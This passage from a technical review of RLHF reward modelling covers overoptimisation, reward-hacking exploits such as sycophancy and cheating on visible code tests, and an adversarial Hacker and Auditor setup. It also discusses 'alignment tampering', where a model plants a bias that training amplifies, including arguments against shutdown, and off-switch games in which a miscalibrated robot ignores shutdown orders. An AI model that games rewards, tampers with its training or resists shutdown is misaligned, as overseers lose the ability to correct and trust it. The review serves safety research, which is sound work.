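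These were GPT-3-era models, and the gold model was only a stand-in for people, but the pattern has held up in later work. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that a similar curve fits methods that don't train a separate reward model, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across methods and model sizes. But a developer can't use the 2022 results to work out how much data would be enough because, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out, they include no explicit law for the number of comparisons.

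Stopping optimisation when the true reward peaks would avoid the decline. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the true reward has at most one turning point as optimisation gets stronger. That makes the peak easier to find, but finding it still requires some measure of the true reward.

### Accurate rewards that teach badly

A reward model can also rank every response correctly and still be of little use for training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to low reward variance, which means that the rewards differ little among the responses a policy is likely to give.

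Suppose one reward model scores three likely answers 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, and another scores them 0, 0.5 and 1. Both rank the answers the same way, but the second model's scores have 2,500 times the variance. Policy-gradient reinforcement learning gets a weak signal from the first model because it scores all three answers about equally. Multiplying its scores by 50 would solve the problem here, but not if very unlikely answers already had scores at the ends of the permitted scale.

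Razin and colleagues prove that the minimum time needed for a given improvement grows as the variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to a thousandth raises this minimum tenfold. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly can be fast if it gives a much higher reward to a single good answer. This second result uses a simplified policy that can adjust each answer's probability separately.

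They tested the idea on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, using another reward model's scores as the true rewards. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of responses and made a sixth by moving the true rewards closer together without changing their order. They then put all the rewards on a common scale and trained the language model on each.

| Reward used for training | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Reward variance |
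|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 66.0% | 0.630 |
| Trained only on other responses | 58.7% | 0.314 |
| True reward | 100% | 0.256 |
| True reward, squeezed | 100% | 0.111 |

Training on the squeezed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of rounds, training on one learned reward worked better than training on the true reward. Across the rewards tested, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one round, while accuracy on the policy's own responses correlated at −0.28. An average of variance and accuracy correlated most strongly, at 0.94.

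Accuracy still matters. With longer training, the policies trained on learned rewards stopped improving sooner, and their true reward could fall. Razin and colleagues also show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n sampling, which uses only the ranking. Slow learning is a different problem from exploiting errors, but it makes early training results hard to interpret, because a policy may improve quickly on a flawed reward or slowly on a perfect one.

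### When the remaining errors would be harmless

Several recent results state conditions under which errors can do only limited damage. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives one for policies trained with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. With β again as the strength of the penalty,

loss ≤ (1/(2β)) × coverage × variance of the error

The loss counts true reward minus the penalty. The variance of the error describes how much the gap between learned and true reward varies across a set of test responses. Coverage is the largest factor by which training makes any response more common than it is in that set. (Strictly, it is the largest factor across policies trained on the learned reward, the true reward or any blend of the two.)

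In the example at the start of this section, the variance of the error is about 0.1. With β at 1, training makes bad responses 129 times as common, so the bound is about 6.5, compared with an actual loss of about 1.2. A test set in which 10% of responses were bad would reduce the coverage factor to 1.3 but raise the variance to 9, so the bound would still be 5.8. Whatever the test set, the bound is small only if the errors are small, or nearly constant, on the responses that the trained policy will often produce.

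Other results replace this condition with others. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) guarantees a minimum improvement in true reward if the learned reward has a known correlation with the true reward and the policy stays close enough to a reference policy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) assumes a known limit on the error at each distance from the starting policy, and treats establishing that limit for a real evaluator as a separate empirical problem.

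Measuring these quantities takes many responses when errors are rare. For best-of-1,000 to pick a bad response less than 1% of the time, bad responses with top scores must be rarer than about 1 in 100,000. Establishing this with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 randomly drawn responses without a single bad one, compared with about 4,800 for best-of-16. Running best-of-1,000 and examining only the responses it picks would require much less checking, since about 300 without a bad one would support the same 1% limit. But that result would apply only to the same starting model, the same number of candidates and similar prompts.

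## How far have newer methods reduced the errors?

On some tests, newer reward models make far fewer errors than older ones. The public benchmark RM-Bench includes hard pairs in which the worse answer has the more attractive style. A 2024 reward model from Skywork AI picked the better answer in 49.3% of these pairs, about the rate expected by chance. Its 2025 successor, Skywork-V2-8B, did so in 86.5%, though it is no larger and uses the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula. Across seven benchmarks, the new model averaged 85.8 and the 2024 model 69.1. The best earlier open model in the comparison averaged 73.8, despite being nearly nine times as large as the new one. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) attributes the improvement to better training data.

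### Cleaner comparisons

Liu and colleagues collected 40 million comparisons from public sources and trained on 26 million of them. They chose and corrected the data in rounds:

1. People label a set of comparisons under a strict protocol. They may search the web or have a program run, but they make the final judgement themselves.
2. A reward model trains on comparisons that language models have labelled, then takes a test on the ones that people labelled.
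3. For each comparison that the reward model gets wrong, the system fetches up to eight similar ones from a pool of unchecked data. For one that it gets right with 90% confidence, the system fetches only one.
4. Language models label the new comparisons, with similar human-labelled examples in front of them.

After eight rounds, the process continues without people. A public comparison can stay as it is if the current reward model agrees with its label; otherwise, language models judge it.

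Adding more data did little by itself. In an early version of the data, 12 million extra unchecked comparisons did not improve on the starting model, while about 290,000 checked ones were enough to beat the best earlier open model. In a smaller experiment, filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3 points.

How people labeled the data also mattered. When they saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels improved the score by 0.4 points. Notes from a language model on what to look for increased the gain to 1.1 points, and the full protocol, with search engines and other tools, increased it to 3.2. Some errors in older reward models may therefore come from raters who couldn't check the facts.

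The second and third steps amount to an audit, because they test the reward model against human judgements, find where it fails and direct new data there. But the search covers only comparisons that already exist in public data sets, and the later automatic stage can miss any fault that the reward model shares with those data. After this checking, other researchers still found a preference for invented details in Skywork-V2-8B.

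### Reasoning before scoring

An ordinary reward model outputs a number directly. Some newer ones first write an analysis of the answers, where they can redo a calculation or trace a program before giving a verdict. The cleanest evidence that this helps comes from running the same model with different amounts of reasoning. Liu and colleagues list such results for o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025, on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons.

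| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Maths | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low effort | 63.0 | 69.4 | 83.4 | 83.3 | 74.8 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 62.3 | 86.7 | 85.7 | 92.9 | 81.9 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100 | 86.2 |
| Skywork-V2-8B, no written reasoning | 76.6 | 75.5 | 89.3 | 78.6 | 80.0 |

More effort helped most in reasoning and coding, where a judge can work out which answer is right, and much less with knowledge questions, where judging depends on recalling a fact.

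The results for models trained specifically as reasoning judges are less consistent. J1-Llama-70B scored higher than a strong ordinary reward model of the same size on RM-Bench (82.7 vs. 75.4) but lower on JudgeBench (60.0 vs. 70.2). Skywork-V2-8B beat both models on both benchmarks. The models had different training data, so these gaps don't isolate the effect of reasoning. Newer judges would probably do better.

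On another benchmark, a majority vote over 32 of J1's analyses raised its accuracy only from 72.9% to 73.7%. If its mistakes were mostly random, the vote should have removed many of them. It seems more likely that the model makes the same mistakes each time.

### Removing spurious features

Other methods try to stop a reward model from relying on features such as length. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, describe three of them:

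- **InfoRM** limits how much information about a response the network retains, while rewarding it for retaining whatever predicts people's choices. Irrelevant details should then drop out.
- **RRM** adds comparisons in which a good answer to a different question loses. A polished style can't win these comparisons, because the polished answer is off topic.
- **WARM** trains several reward models from the same starting point and averages their internal weights, so that mistakes peculiar to one of them tend to cancel.

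InfoRM can substantially reduce sycophancy. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a sycophancy rate of 67.6% for a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with ordinary RLHF and 43.7% with InfoRM. The helpfulness score was also lower with InfoRM, at 65.2 compared with 79.2.

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, edit a finished reward model instead of training a new one. They look for neurons, the network's individual units, whose activity rises or falls with one of five style features: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text, and overlap with the words of the question. They fix each of these neurons, less than 2% of the total, at its median value so that differences in its activity can no longer affect the reward.

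The edit barely changed benchmark accuracy, which rose from 88.96% to 89.13% for one reward model and from 86.68% to 86.80% for another. It had more effect on a Llama policy trained on data labelled by the first reward model, raising the policy's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 37.5% to 41.9%. Labels from a reward model 35 times as large gave 40.6%. But with a Gemma policy, the adjusted win rate rose by only 0.4 points and the unadjusted rate fell slightly.

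This method also needs a list of spurious features and a way to count each one. Someone has to find a bias before the method can remove it, so the method depends on an audit and can't replace one.

### Reward models that search for their own failures

A reward model can help find its own faults. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025), a system called REFORM starts with a policy trained to write the kind of response that people prefer. At each step, the policy proposes several likely next tokens, and REFORM chooses among them to make the reward as low as possible. This should produce a good response with a low score. REFORM also does the reverse, using a policy trained on flipped preferences to write bad responses with high scores.

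Pathmanathan and Huang's method keeps a good response only if the reward model scores it below the known bad answer to the same prompt, and a bad response only if it scores above the known good answer. The method then adds these failures to the training data as correctly labeled comparisons. They made variants for 5% of the original comparisons, which added about 10% to the training data, whereas RRM made the data eight times as large.

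Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) then disturbed the test responses by padding them, or by capitalising, repeating or misspelling harmful words. In the version published in July 2026, they report that robustness improved by 35% to 45% on average, though the retrained models did slightly worse when harmful words were in capitals. Accuracy on undisturbed comparisons fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on one data set and from 68.75% to 67.01% on another. Each data set had 512 test comparisons, so these drops amount to about three and nine comparisons and could be due to chance.

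The search was effective at finding good responses with low scores, a kind of failure that simpler methods missed. But it doesn't show why a response fails. Pathmanathan and Huang don't claim that the result is universally robust, because there are too many possible failures to generate them all.

### A Hacker and an Auditor

Beigi and colleagues divide the search between two models. The Hacker is a language model trained to get high scores from a fixed reward model. The Auditor is a small network trained to tell whether a high-scoring response is good or an exploit. It reads the reward model's internal values just before the last layer, which contain more information than the final score. The Hacker loses reward when the Auditor rates its response as a likely exploit, so each model has to adapt as the other improves.

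The Auditor needs examples of both kinds. The good ones are answers that people preferred, which Beigi and colleagues also checked against a separate measure for each task. To pick out exploits, they give each of the Hacker's responses a suspicion score:

suspicion = (1 − C) × G

G is how much more reward the Hacker's response gets than the preferred answer, divided by the gap in reward between the preferred and rejected answers. C compares two directions inside the reward model, from the rejected answer to the preferred answer and from the rejected answer to the Hacker's response. C is 1 if the directions match and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose the rejected answer scores 1, the preferred answer 3 and the Hacker's response 7, so that G is 2. If C is 0.9, the response looks like a better version of what people liked, and suspicion is 0.2. If C is 0.1, suspicion is 1.8.

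When the Auditor is ready, developers train a new policy on

reward × (Auditor's probability that the response is genuine)^γ

With γ at 2 and a reward of 10, a response that the Auditor considers 89% likely to be genuine keeps 7.9 points, while one at 21% keeps 0.4. These are the average probabilities that the Auditor gave to genuine responses and exploits in one test. (The formula needs positive rewards, since multiplying a negative reward by a fraction would raise it.)

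For comparison, the fourth column of the Llama-3.1-8B results shows RLHF without the Auditor, after the reward model was retrained with the Hacker's responses.

| Measure | Before RLHF | Ordinary RLHF | Retrained reward model | Original reward model with Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Average length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
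| Programs that cheat on visible tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Programs that pass hidden tests | 31.6% | 37.1% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

Repairing the reward model helped, but checking every response during training helped more, even with the reward model left unrepaired. This is evidence against the idea that a developer can audit a reward function once, fix it and then stop checking. However, the result comes from one group, which tested small models and three kinds of exploit it had chosen in advance.

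The Auditor also makes mistakes, with error rates of about 4% to 9% in the final training setup. Beigi and colleagues separately report an average AUC of 0.82, meaning the Auditor ranks a random genuine response above a random exploit 82% of the time. With error rates that low, the AUC on the same responses would be at least 0.85, so the two figures presumably come from different tests.

The Auditor is less reliable on kinds of exploits it wasn't trained on. An Auditor trained on sycophancy was fairly good at spotting excessive length, but AUCs between code and the other two tasks were 0.55 to 0.62, where 0.5 is guessing. Training with the sycophancy Auditor lowered the rate of cheating on code tests from 61.3% to 48.2%, while an Auditor trained on code lowered it to 19.6%.

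### Automating the check

These methods automate much of the audit, so it can cover far more responses than people could examine. The Auditor is also applied to the responses that training produces, which a fixed benchmark doesn't include.

An auditor that learns what is good from the same human raters as the reward model is less independent of it. Suppose the reward model wrongly favours 100 kinds of bad response, 40 of them because the raters favoured them too. The auditor may catch nearly all of the other 60 and none of the 40. If its test set also comes from those raters, it will look almost perfect, because the test won't count the 40 misses as errors.

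Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that their Auditor may miss faults that come from the preference data, or exploits that lie in the same direction as the answers people preferred. Checking the good examples against a separate measure reduces the problem but brings in an outside standard. REFORM has a similar dependence, because it assumes that the preference-trained policy correctly identifies good responses. Pathmanathan and Huang used Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 to test that assumption, and suggest adding human labels to make the method more reliable.

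Using the Auditor in training creates another problem. The reward multiplied by the Auditor's probability is itself a learned reward function, and a policy trained on it will move towards responses that the Auditor wrongly accepts. Beigi and colleagues keep the Auditor fixed at this stage, arguing that it has already been trained against an opponent designed to fool it. Continuing to train it might not help either. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often settle on shared blind spots instead of eliminating them.

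The evidence that the Auditor works comes from outside this loop. Beigi and colleagues measured sycophancy with a separate test, ran programs on hidden tests and had GPT-4o compare the policies' answers. A developer who relied only on the Auditor's approval could not tell whether the policy had improved or had learned to get past the Auditor.

### When the better answers carry the bias

Even an independent rater can teach a reward model to favor a spurious feature if that feature consistently accompanies better answers. Hahm and colleagues deliberately created this situation by training Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, to give one of two kinds of answer when a prompt contained the words "can you". One kind was accurate and safe but repeatedly mentioned "AI". The other told the user to do something harmful without any warning and did not mention AI. On a general sample of prompts, 19.4%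 of the model's responses contained "AI".

The model then went through RLHF. It wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, GPT-4.1 ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst answers to each prompt became a training pair. Only the preferred answer contained the keyword in 41.21% of pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 0.12%.

Given two answers with similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the keyword 79.4% of the time. But in a similar test, the reward model trained on GPT-4.1's rankings gave the version with the keyword a higher score 76.9% of the time, because it had learned to treat the keyword as part of what made the better answers better.

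Training on this reward model with PPO raised the share of responses containing the keyword from 19.4% to 100%, and DPO had the same result. Best-of-16 sampling raised it from 20% to 60%. The policy's answers also improved, so a developer who tracked only their quality would have concluded that training had succeeded.

To check whether this depended on an AI rater, Hahm and colleagues recruited 20 people, who each chose the best and worst of four answers for 50 prompts. Of the 993 usable results, 36.05% had the keyword only in the best answer and 1.31% only in the worst. People and GPT-4.1 chose the same best answer 54.16% of the time, but both strongly favoured answers that carried the bias.

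Best-of-n sampling also amplified nine other planted biases, including sexist and militarist propaganda, promotion of brands such as Tesla and Coca-Cola, and arguments against switching the model off.

The main control experiment separated quality from the keyword. When answers with and without the keyword were about equally good, best-of-n sampling didn't make the keyword more frequent. When answers with the keyword were only slightly better, best-of-16 still raised its frequency from 11.0% to 33.2%. The effect didn't require the words "can you", since the frequency also rose, from 45.4% to 97.2%, in a model that linked quality to the keyword on all prompts.

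### Better reward models did not fix it

Hahm and colleagues next tried four reward models that had not been trained on the tampered data, including Skywork-V2-8B. All four passed the obvious test for a bias toward the keyword. When two answers had similar content, they scored the one with the keyword higher only 12.9% to 30.3% of the time. Yet best-of-n sampling with each model still made the keyword more common, because most of the policy's good answers contained it.

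The reward models don't seem to be at fault for this, since even a perfect reward function would choose a safe answer that mentions AI too often over a harmful one that doesn't. Best-of-n can only choose from what the policy writes, so the system could still end up biased even if an audit correctly passed the reward function. Reinforcement learning might find good answers without the keyword, but Hahm and colleagues tested these outside reward models only with best-of-n.

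The three methods for resisting spurious features used the tampered comparisons as training data. The table's last two columns give the highest values Hahm and colleagues report from PPO training. A win means beating the original policy's answer.

| Method | Favours the keyword when content is similar | Responses with the keyword | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoRM | 87.0% | 59% | 64% |
| RRM | 62.6% | 67% | 70% |
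| WARM | 96.8% | 100% | over 90% |

InfoRM and WARM favoured the keyword even more than the ordinary reward model did. InfoRM keeps whatever predicts people's choices, and the keyword predicted them very well, which may be why InfoRM favoured it. WARM cancels mistakes that differ between reward models, but these models all learned the same mistake from the same data, which may be why WARM didn't help. RRM's extra comparisons weakened the link between the keyword and winning, but the keyword still appeared only in the winning answer more than twice as often as only in the losing one. InfoRM and RRM did slow the spread of the keyword, but they also held back the improvement in quality.

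Collecting fresh comparisons from the trained policy and starting again had a similar drawback. By the fifth round, the keyword was spreading much more slowly, but quality was improving much more slowly too. By then, both answers in most pairs contained the keyword, so the comparisons provided less information about it.

### From a planted bias to ordinary training

Nothing in the experiment requires the model to intend to manipulate its own training, though the word "tampering" suggests it. The researchers planted the link between quality and the keyword, and in the main setup they made it extreme by pairing the keyword with safe advice and its absence with dangerous advice. The choice usually isn't so stark for ordinary models. Hahm and colleagues say it is still an open question whether the effect arises naturally.

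Two further experiments come closer to ordinary training. In the first, the researchers trained reward models on the tampered comparisons, then used them to train two policies in which quality and the keyword were not linked. The keyword became more common, but by much less, rising from 10.0% to 21.4% in one policy and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. In the second, they mixed tampered comparisons into an ordinary data set. These had no clear effect when they made up 3% of the data, but at 5%, best-of-n sampling amplified the keyword about as much as with the fully tampered set.

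These results are fairly strong evidence that when a feature goes with quality throughout the data, a learner can't determine from comparisons alone whether people wanted the feature or the quality, however well it fits the comparisons. That applies to natural correlations as much as planted ones. The results are weak evidence of how often the problem occurs, because real data sets often combine answers from many models, and a link that holds in one model's answers may be absent in another's. A typical developer therefore shouldn't expect the jump from 19% to 100% on the basis of these results.

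A developer can look for the problem before training by sampling answers from the starting model and checking which features become more common as quality rises. This works for features that someone thinks to measure. Hahm and colleagues also tried to detect the problem without naming the feature, by testing whether a model's answers to a prompt fell into two distinct groups with different rewards. The test flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the tampered model and 2 for an ordinary one. The most common two-word phrase in the flagged prompts was "can you", but 56% of them did not contain it, so a person would still have to examine the answers to find out what was wrong.

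## Could a learner that knows its own uncertainty do without an outside check?

When Hahm and colleagues paired good answers with a keyword, the comparisons could not show whether people wanted good answers or the keyword. The reward model produced a single set of scores anyway. A different kind of learner would consider both explanations, notice that they imply different scores for a good answer without the keyword, and ask someone. If this worked in general, nobody would have to certify any one learned reward function, because the learner would find the gaps in its knowledge and ask people to fill them.

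### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this idea into a formal game, now usually called an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on preferences that only the human knows. The robot starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each reward function it considers possible, and updates these probabilities based on what the human does. Both players know the prior. Learning and teaching both raise the shared reward, so nobody has to program the robot to learn or tell the human to teach.

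In one example, the human makes two items, each a staple or a paperclip, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose staples are worth 0.51 each to the human and paperclips 0.49. Working alone, she would make two staples. But if she does that here, a robot that starts with no idea of her tastes and assumes she is acting as if alone will estimate the value of a staple at 0.75 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02 points, and the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. So acting like an expert working alone, as inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes the human does, is not always the best way to teach.

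Finding the best strategies takes a lot of computation. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes the general planning problem as still intractable for a robot that must respond in real time, and solves it exactly only where a single step can resolve the robot's uncertainty. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for repeated games that approach about 63% of the best possible performance, and proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. These are worst-case limits, and practical systems now handle larger problems. Earlier experiments used about ten or fewer possible reward parameters, while *AssistanceZero* (2025) used a Minecraft-like building game with about 10^400 possible reward parameters.

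### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses the same approach to study whether a robot would let a human switch it off. The robot is considering an action but is unsure how much the action is worth to the human. It can act immediately without consulting her, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her decision. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, and the human knows which.

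| Robot's choice | Result if the action is worth +10 | Result if it is worth −20 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −20 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let the human decide | 10 | 0 | 8 |

Waiting is best because the human stops the action only when it would do harm. If U is the value of the action, the gain over the robot's next best choice is the smaller of two numbers:

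- P(U > 0) × (average of U when it is positive), here 0.8 × 10 = 8
- P(U < 0) × (average loss when U is negative), here 0.2 × 20 = 4

The first is the gain over switching off and the second is the gain over acting at once, so waiting gains 4. Neither number can be negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that if the human always chooses correctly, deferring is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to both benefit and harm.

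Now suppose the robot is certain that the action is worth +10. It calculates that acting at once is worth 10 and that waiting is also worth 10, because the human would approve, so it expects no gain from deferring. If the action is really worth −20, waiting would avoid a loss of 20, but the robot ignores this benefit because it gives that possibility zero probability. Even a tiny penalty for waiting would then make bypassing the human the better choice by its calculation.

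### Human mistakes and fading deference

People also make mistakes, which matter more as the robot becomes more confident. The next table keeps the values of +10 and −20 but varies the robot's confidence. The last column assumes the human makes the wrong decision equally often in both cases.

| Probability the robot gives to +10 | Average from acting | Average from deferring to a perfect human | Gain | Deferring pays if the human errs less than |
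|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 4 | 33% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.02 | 0.2% |

A robot is sometimes right to defer less to people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the child an off switch, because it has good reason to be confident about what to do and the toddler has little ability to judge. But a robot with unjustified confidence will make the same calculation.

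A designer could keep the robot deferring by making it less certain than the evidence warrants, but this would make it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and forcing it to defer reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. The proposal therefore depends on accurate confidence, and the robot's willingness to defer can't show that its confidence is accurate.

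### When the truth lies outside the range

A robot can also be uncertain about the wrong things. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a risky action that is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on the human's preferences. A safe action is worth 1 and switching off is worth 0. In 10% of cases, a programmer's sign error makes the robot treat the −50 as +54.

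The faulty robot still doesn't know what the human prefers, but it calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both values are higher than those of the alternatives, so nothing the human does can change its choice. In the 5% of cases where the robot is faulty and the true value is −50, it ignores an order to shut down. These cases lower the average result by 2.5 points, and all the others together can raise it by at most 1.9, so the human would do better not to use the robot at all.

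The off-switch result doesn't apply here because it assumes that the robot's probabilities are correct. Designers could respond by including more possibilities, such as the chance of a sign error. Carey accepts that the result would hold if the prior and the range of reward functions contained no mistakes, but argues that reasoning over every possible world and every possible set of values is intractable. Designers will have to use approximations, and their mistakes may fall outside the possibilities they included.

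The robot also can't always detect the problem from its own record. An earlier proposal by Milli and colleagues has the robot follow orders for a while, check how well its model predicts them, and defer permanently if the predictions are poor. Carey imagines a robot that gives a good action and a bad one the same label because it can't tell them apart. The human always orders the good action, so the robot's predictions appear perfect. It passes the test and then performs the bad action every time.

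Leike and colleagues make the related objection that an assistance game replaces the problem of specifying a reward function with the problem of specifying a prior over reward functions. They also point out that real users can't look up their own reward function, as the human in the game can. If users could, they might as well give it to the robot directly.

A prior over reward functions still leaves more room for correction than a single reward function. Suppose the true reward function starts with a probability of one in a million, and each observation is ten times as likely under it as under the alternatives. Six observations bring it to about 50%. But if it starts at zero, no amount of evidence will raise it. And when two reward functions predict exactly the same human choices, evidence can't change their relative probabilities. This applies to a reward function and its negative in Armstrong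 and Mindermann's argument, so the prior must also include assumptions about human rationality.

### Several reward models instead of one

Language model developers usually approximate this kind of uncertainty with an ensemble, a group of reward models trained separately. A single Bradley-Terry model gives each response one score, so equal scores for two responses could mean that people are evenly split or that the model was trained on too little data to rank them. Disagreement within an ensemble is supposed to reveal when data is lacking. Developers can then ask for human judgements or apply the pessimism described earlier by lowering the reward.

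Disagreement among reward models is hard to measure with a small ensemble. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, note that the relative error in an estimated variance is about √(2/(K − 1)) for K models with normally distributed scores. With five models, the error is about 71%. Reducing it to 10% would take about 200 models.

A larger problem is that the models can all make the same mistake. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding*, found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because some errors appeared in every member. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately worked better than those whose members differed only in the last stage of training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy trained on the combined judgement of several models at first became more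 accurate on school maths problems. With further training, its accuracy fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why disagreement can miss this. Suppose each model's error is the sum of a shared part and an independent part. For J models,

variance of the average score's error = shared variance + (independent variance)/J

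expected disagreement = (J − 1)/J × independent variance

Disagreement here means the average squared distance of the models' scores from their mean. The shared variance doesn't appear in the second formula.

| Number of models | Shared variance | Independent variance | Error variance of the average | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 | 0.80 | 3.20 |

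The members of the ensemble in the last row disagree most, and their average is the most accurate. Adding 95 models to the first ensemble hardly helps, because averaging reduces only the independent part of the error.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that no analysis of the scores alone can recover the shared part. Suppose five models each give an answer 8 points. The answer may deserve 8, or it may deserve 3 and contain an invented quotation that every model overrates by 5. The scores are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires either extra assumptions or an "external anchor", such as a human check or a program that tests the answer. A stronger language model can serve as an anchor, but noise in its judgements looks exactly like an error that the ensemble shares. Two anchors can correct for this if their errors are independent of each other and of the ensemble's. Such independence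 is more plausible for a judge and a program than for two related language models.

### Is the uncertainty accurate during training?

A reward model is calibrated if the responses it gives an 80% chance of winning a comparison win about 80% of the time. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares several ways of estimating uncertainty by how well calibrated they are. It also gives each response a range of plausible rewards and counts how often a model is confident but wrong, meaning that the worse response's range lies entirely above the better one's. The size of the model and the network it started from mattered most, and many earlier projects could have chosen a better starting network.

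These measurements use a fixed set of comparisons, so good calibration may not last once a policy searches for high scores. If a reward model's ranges contain the true reward for 95% of ordinary responses, and half of the misses are overestimates, there is a 92% chance that at least one of 100 responses has a true reward below its entire range. Best-of-100 sampling will tend to pick such a response because its score is too high. So the ranges can be accurate on average and still fail often for the responses that users see.

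Direct evidence on this point is limited and mixed:

- Gleave and Irving (2022), as Afrin and Shihab report, found that an ensemble's estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to its actual error.
- *POETS* (2026) reports well-calibrated uncertainty for an ensemble that designs molecules. This test used candidates that the system itself had generated, so it comes closer to the conditions of training. But the benchmark could supply the true score of every molecule, which is exactly what developers lack when they learn rewards from people.
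- *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) found that more cautious training on existing data did not make later training safer when the policy could exploit the reward model on unfamiliar responses.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) proposes a partial remedy. It uses conformal prediction, which sets the width of each uncertainty range so that a chosen share of held-out cases fall inside, and accounts for that width when training the policy. But conformal guarantees normally require new cases to resemble the held-out ones, and according to the same paper, policies inevitably produce responses unlike the reward model's training data. To keep the guarantee, developers would need fresh judgements of the policy's responses as it changes.

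The policy's own confidence isn't a safe substitute for an outside check. According to *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), reinforcement learning with checkable answers makes language models overconfident because of how it rewards whole answers. A system that asks for help only when its policy is unsure could therefore ask less often after training, even where it still makes mistakes.

### Choosing what to ask

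Active learning uses uncertainty to decide which comparisons people should judge. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports consistent improvements over existing methods in reward-model accuracy and best-of-n sampling. But *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) found little or no benefit over choosing comparisons at random when a policy learned directly from comparisons of its own responses. That study tested only one selection strategy, on models with up to 7 billion parameters. The two results are compatible, since choosing comparisons well could improve a reward model without much improving a policy that already starts from a capable language model.

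Even a good uncertainty-aware learner can miss confident errors, such as Skywork-V2-8B's strong preference for answers with invented details. If it requests labels for the comparisons closest to 50% first, these errors would be among the last it checks. Finding them requires testing against human labels, as Skywork-V2's developers did to choose new data.

Deployed assistants must also decide when to interrupt their users. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) treats a language model's conversation with a user as an assistance game in which the user's intent is hidden. The value-of-information reasoning in its title means asking a question only when the expected benefit of the answer exceeds the harm of interrupting. In the off-switch example, asking raises the uncertain robot's expected score by 4 points, so it should ask if the interruption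 does less than 4 points of harm. The robot that is certain of +10 should never ask.

Current models don't reliably ask for clarification when they are uncertain. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) tested language models on instructions to place a piece when it wasn't always clear which piece the speaker meant. In nearly all their questions, the models named the pieces they might confuse, and three models asked more often when their stated beliefs were more spread out. But that link was weak, and GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 asked too rarely to show that they chose the right moments.

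### What people would still have to check

A learner that flagged uncertain cases would save a lot of human work by letting people concentrate on those cases, but they would still need to check some of its confident decisions. Suppose it handles 10,000 requests, flags 500 for review, and gets 1% of the other 9,500 wrong. Reviewing only the 500 would miss all 95 of those mistakes. A random sample of 300 confident decisions would contain about three of them, and would miss them all only about 5% of the time. Reviewers would need to judge the sample by a standard that doesn't share the learner's errors, and draw a new sample whenever further training changed the policy.

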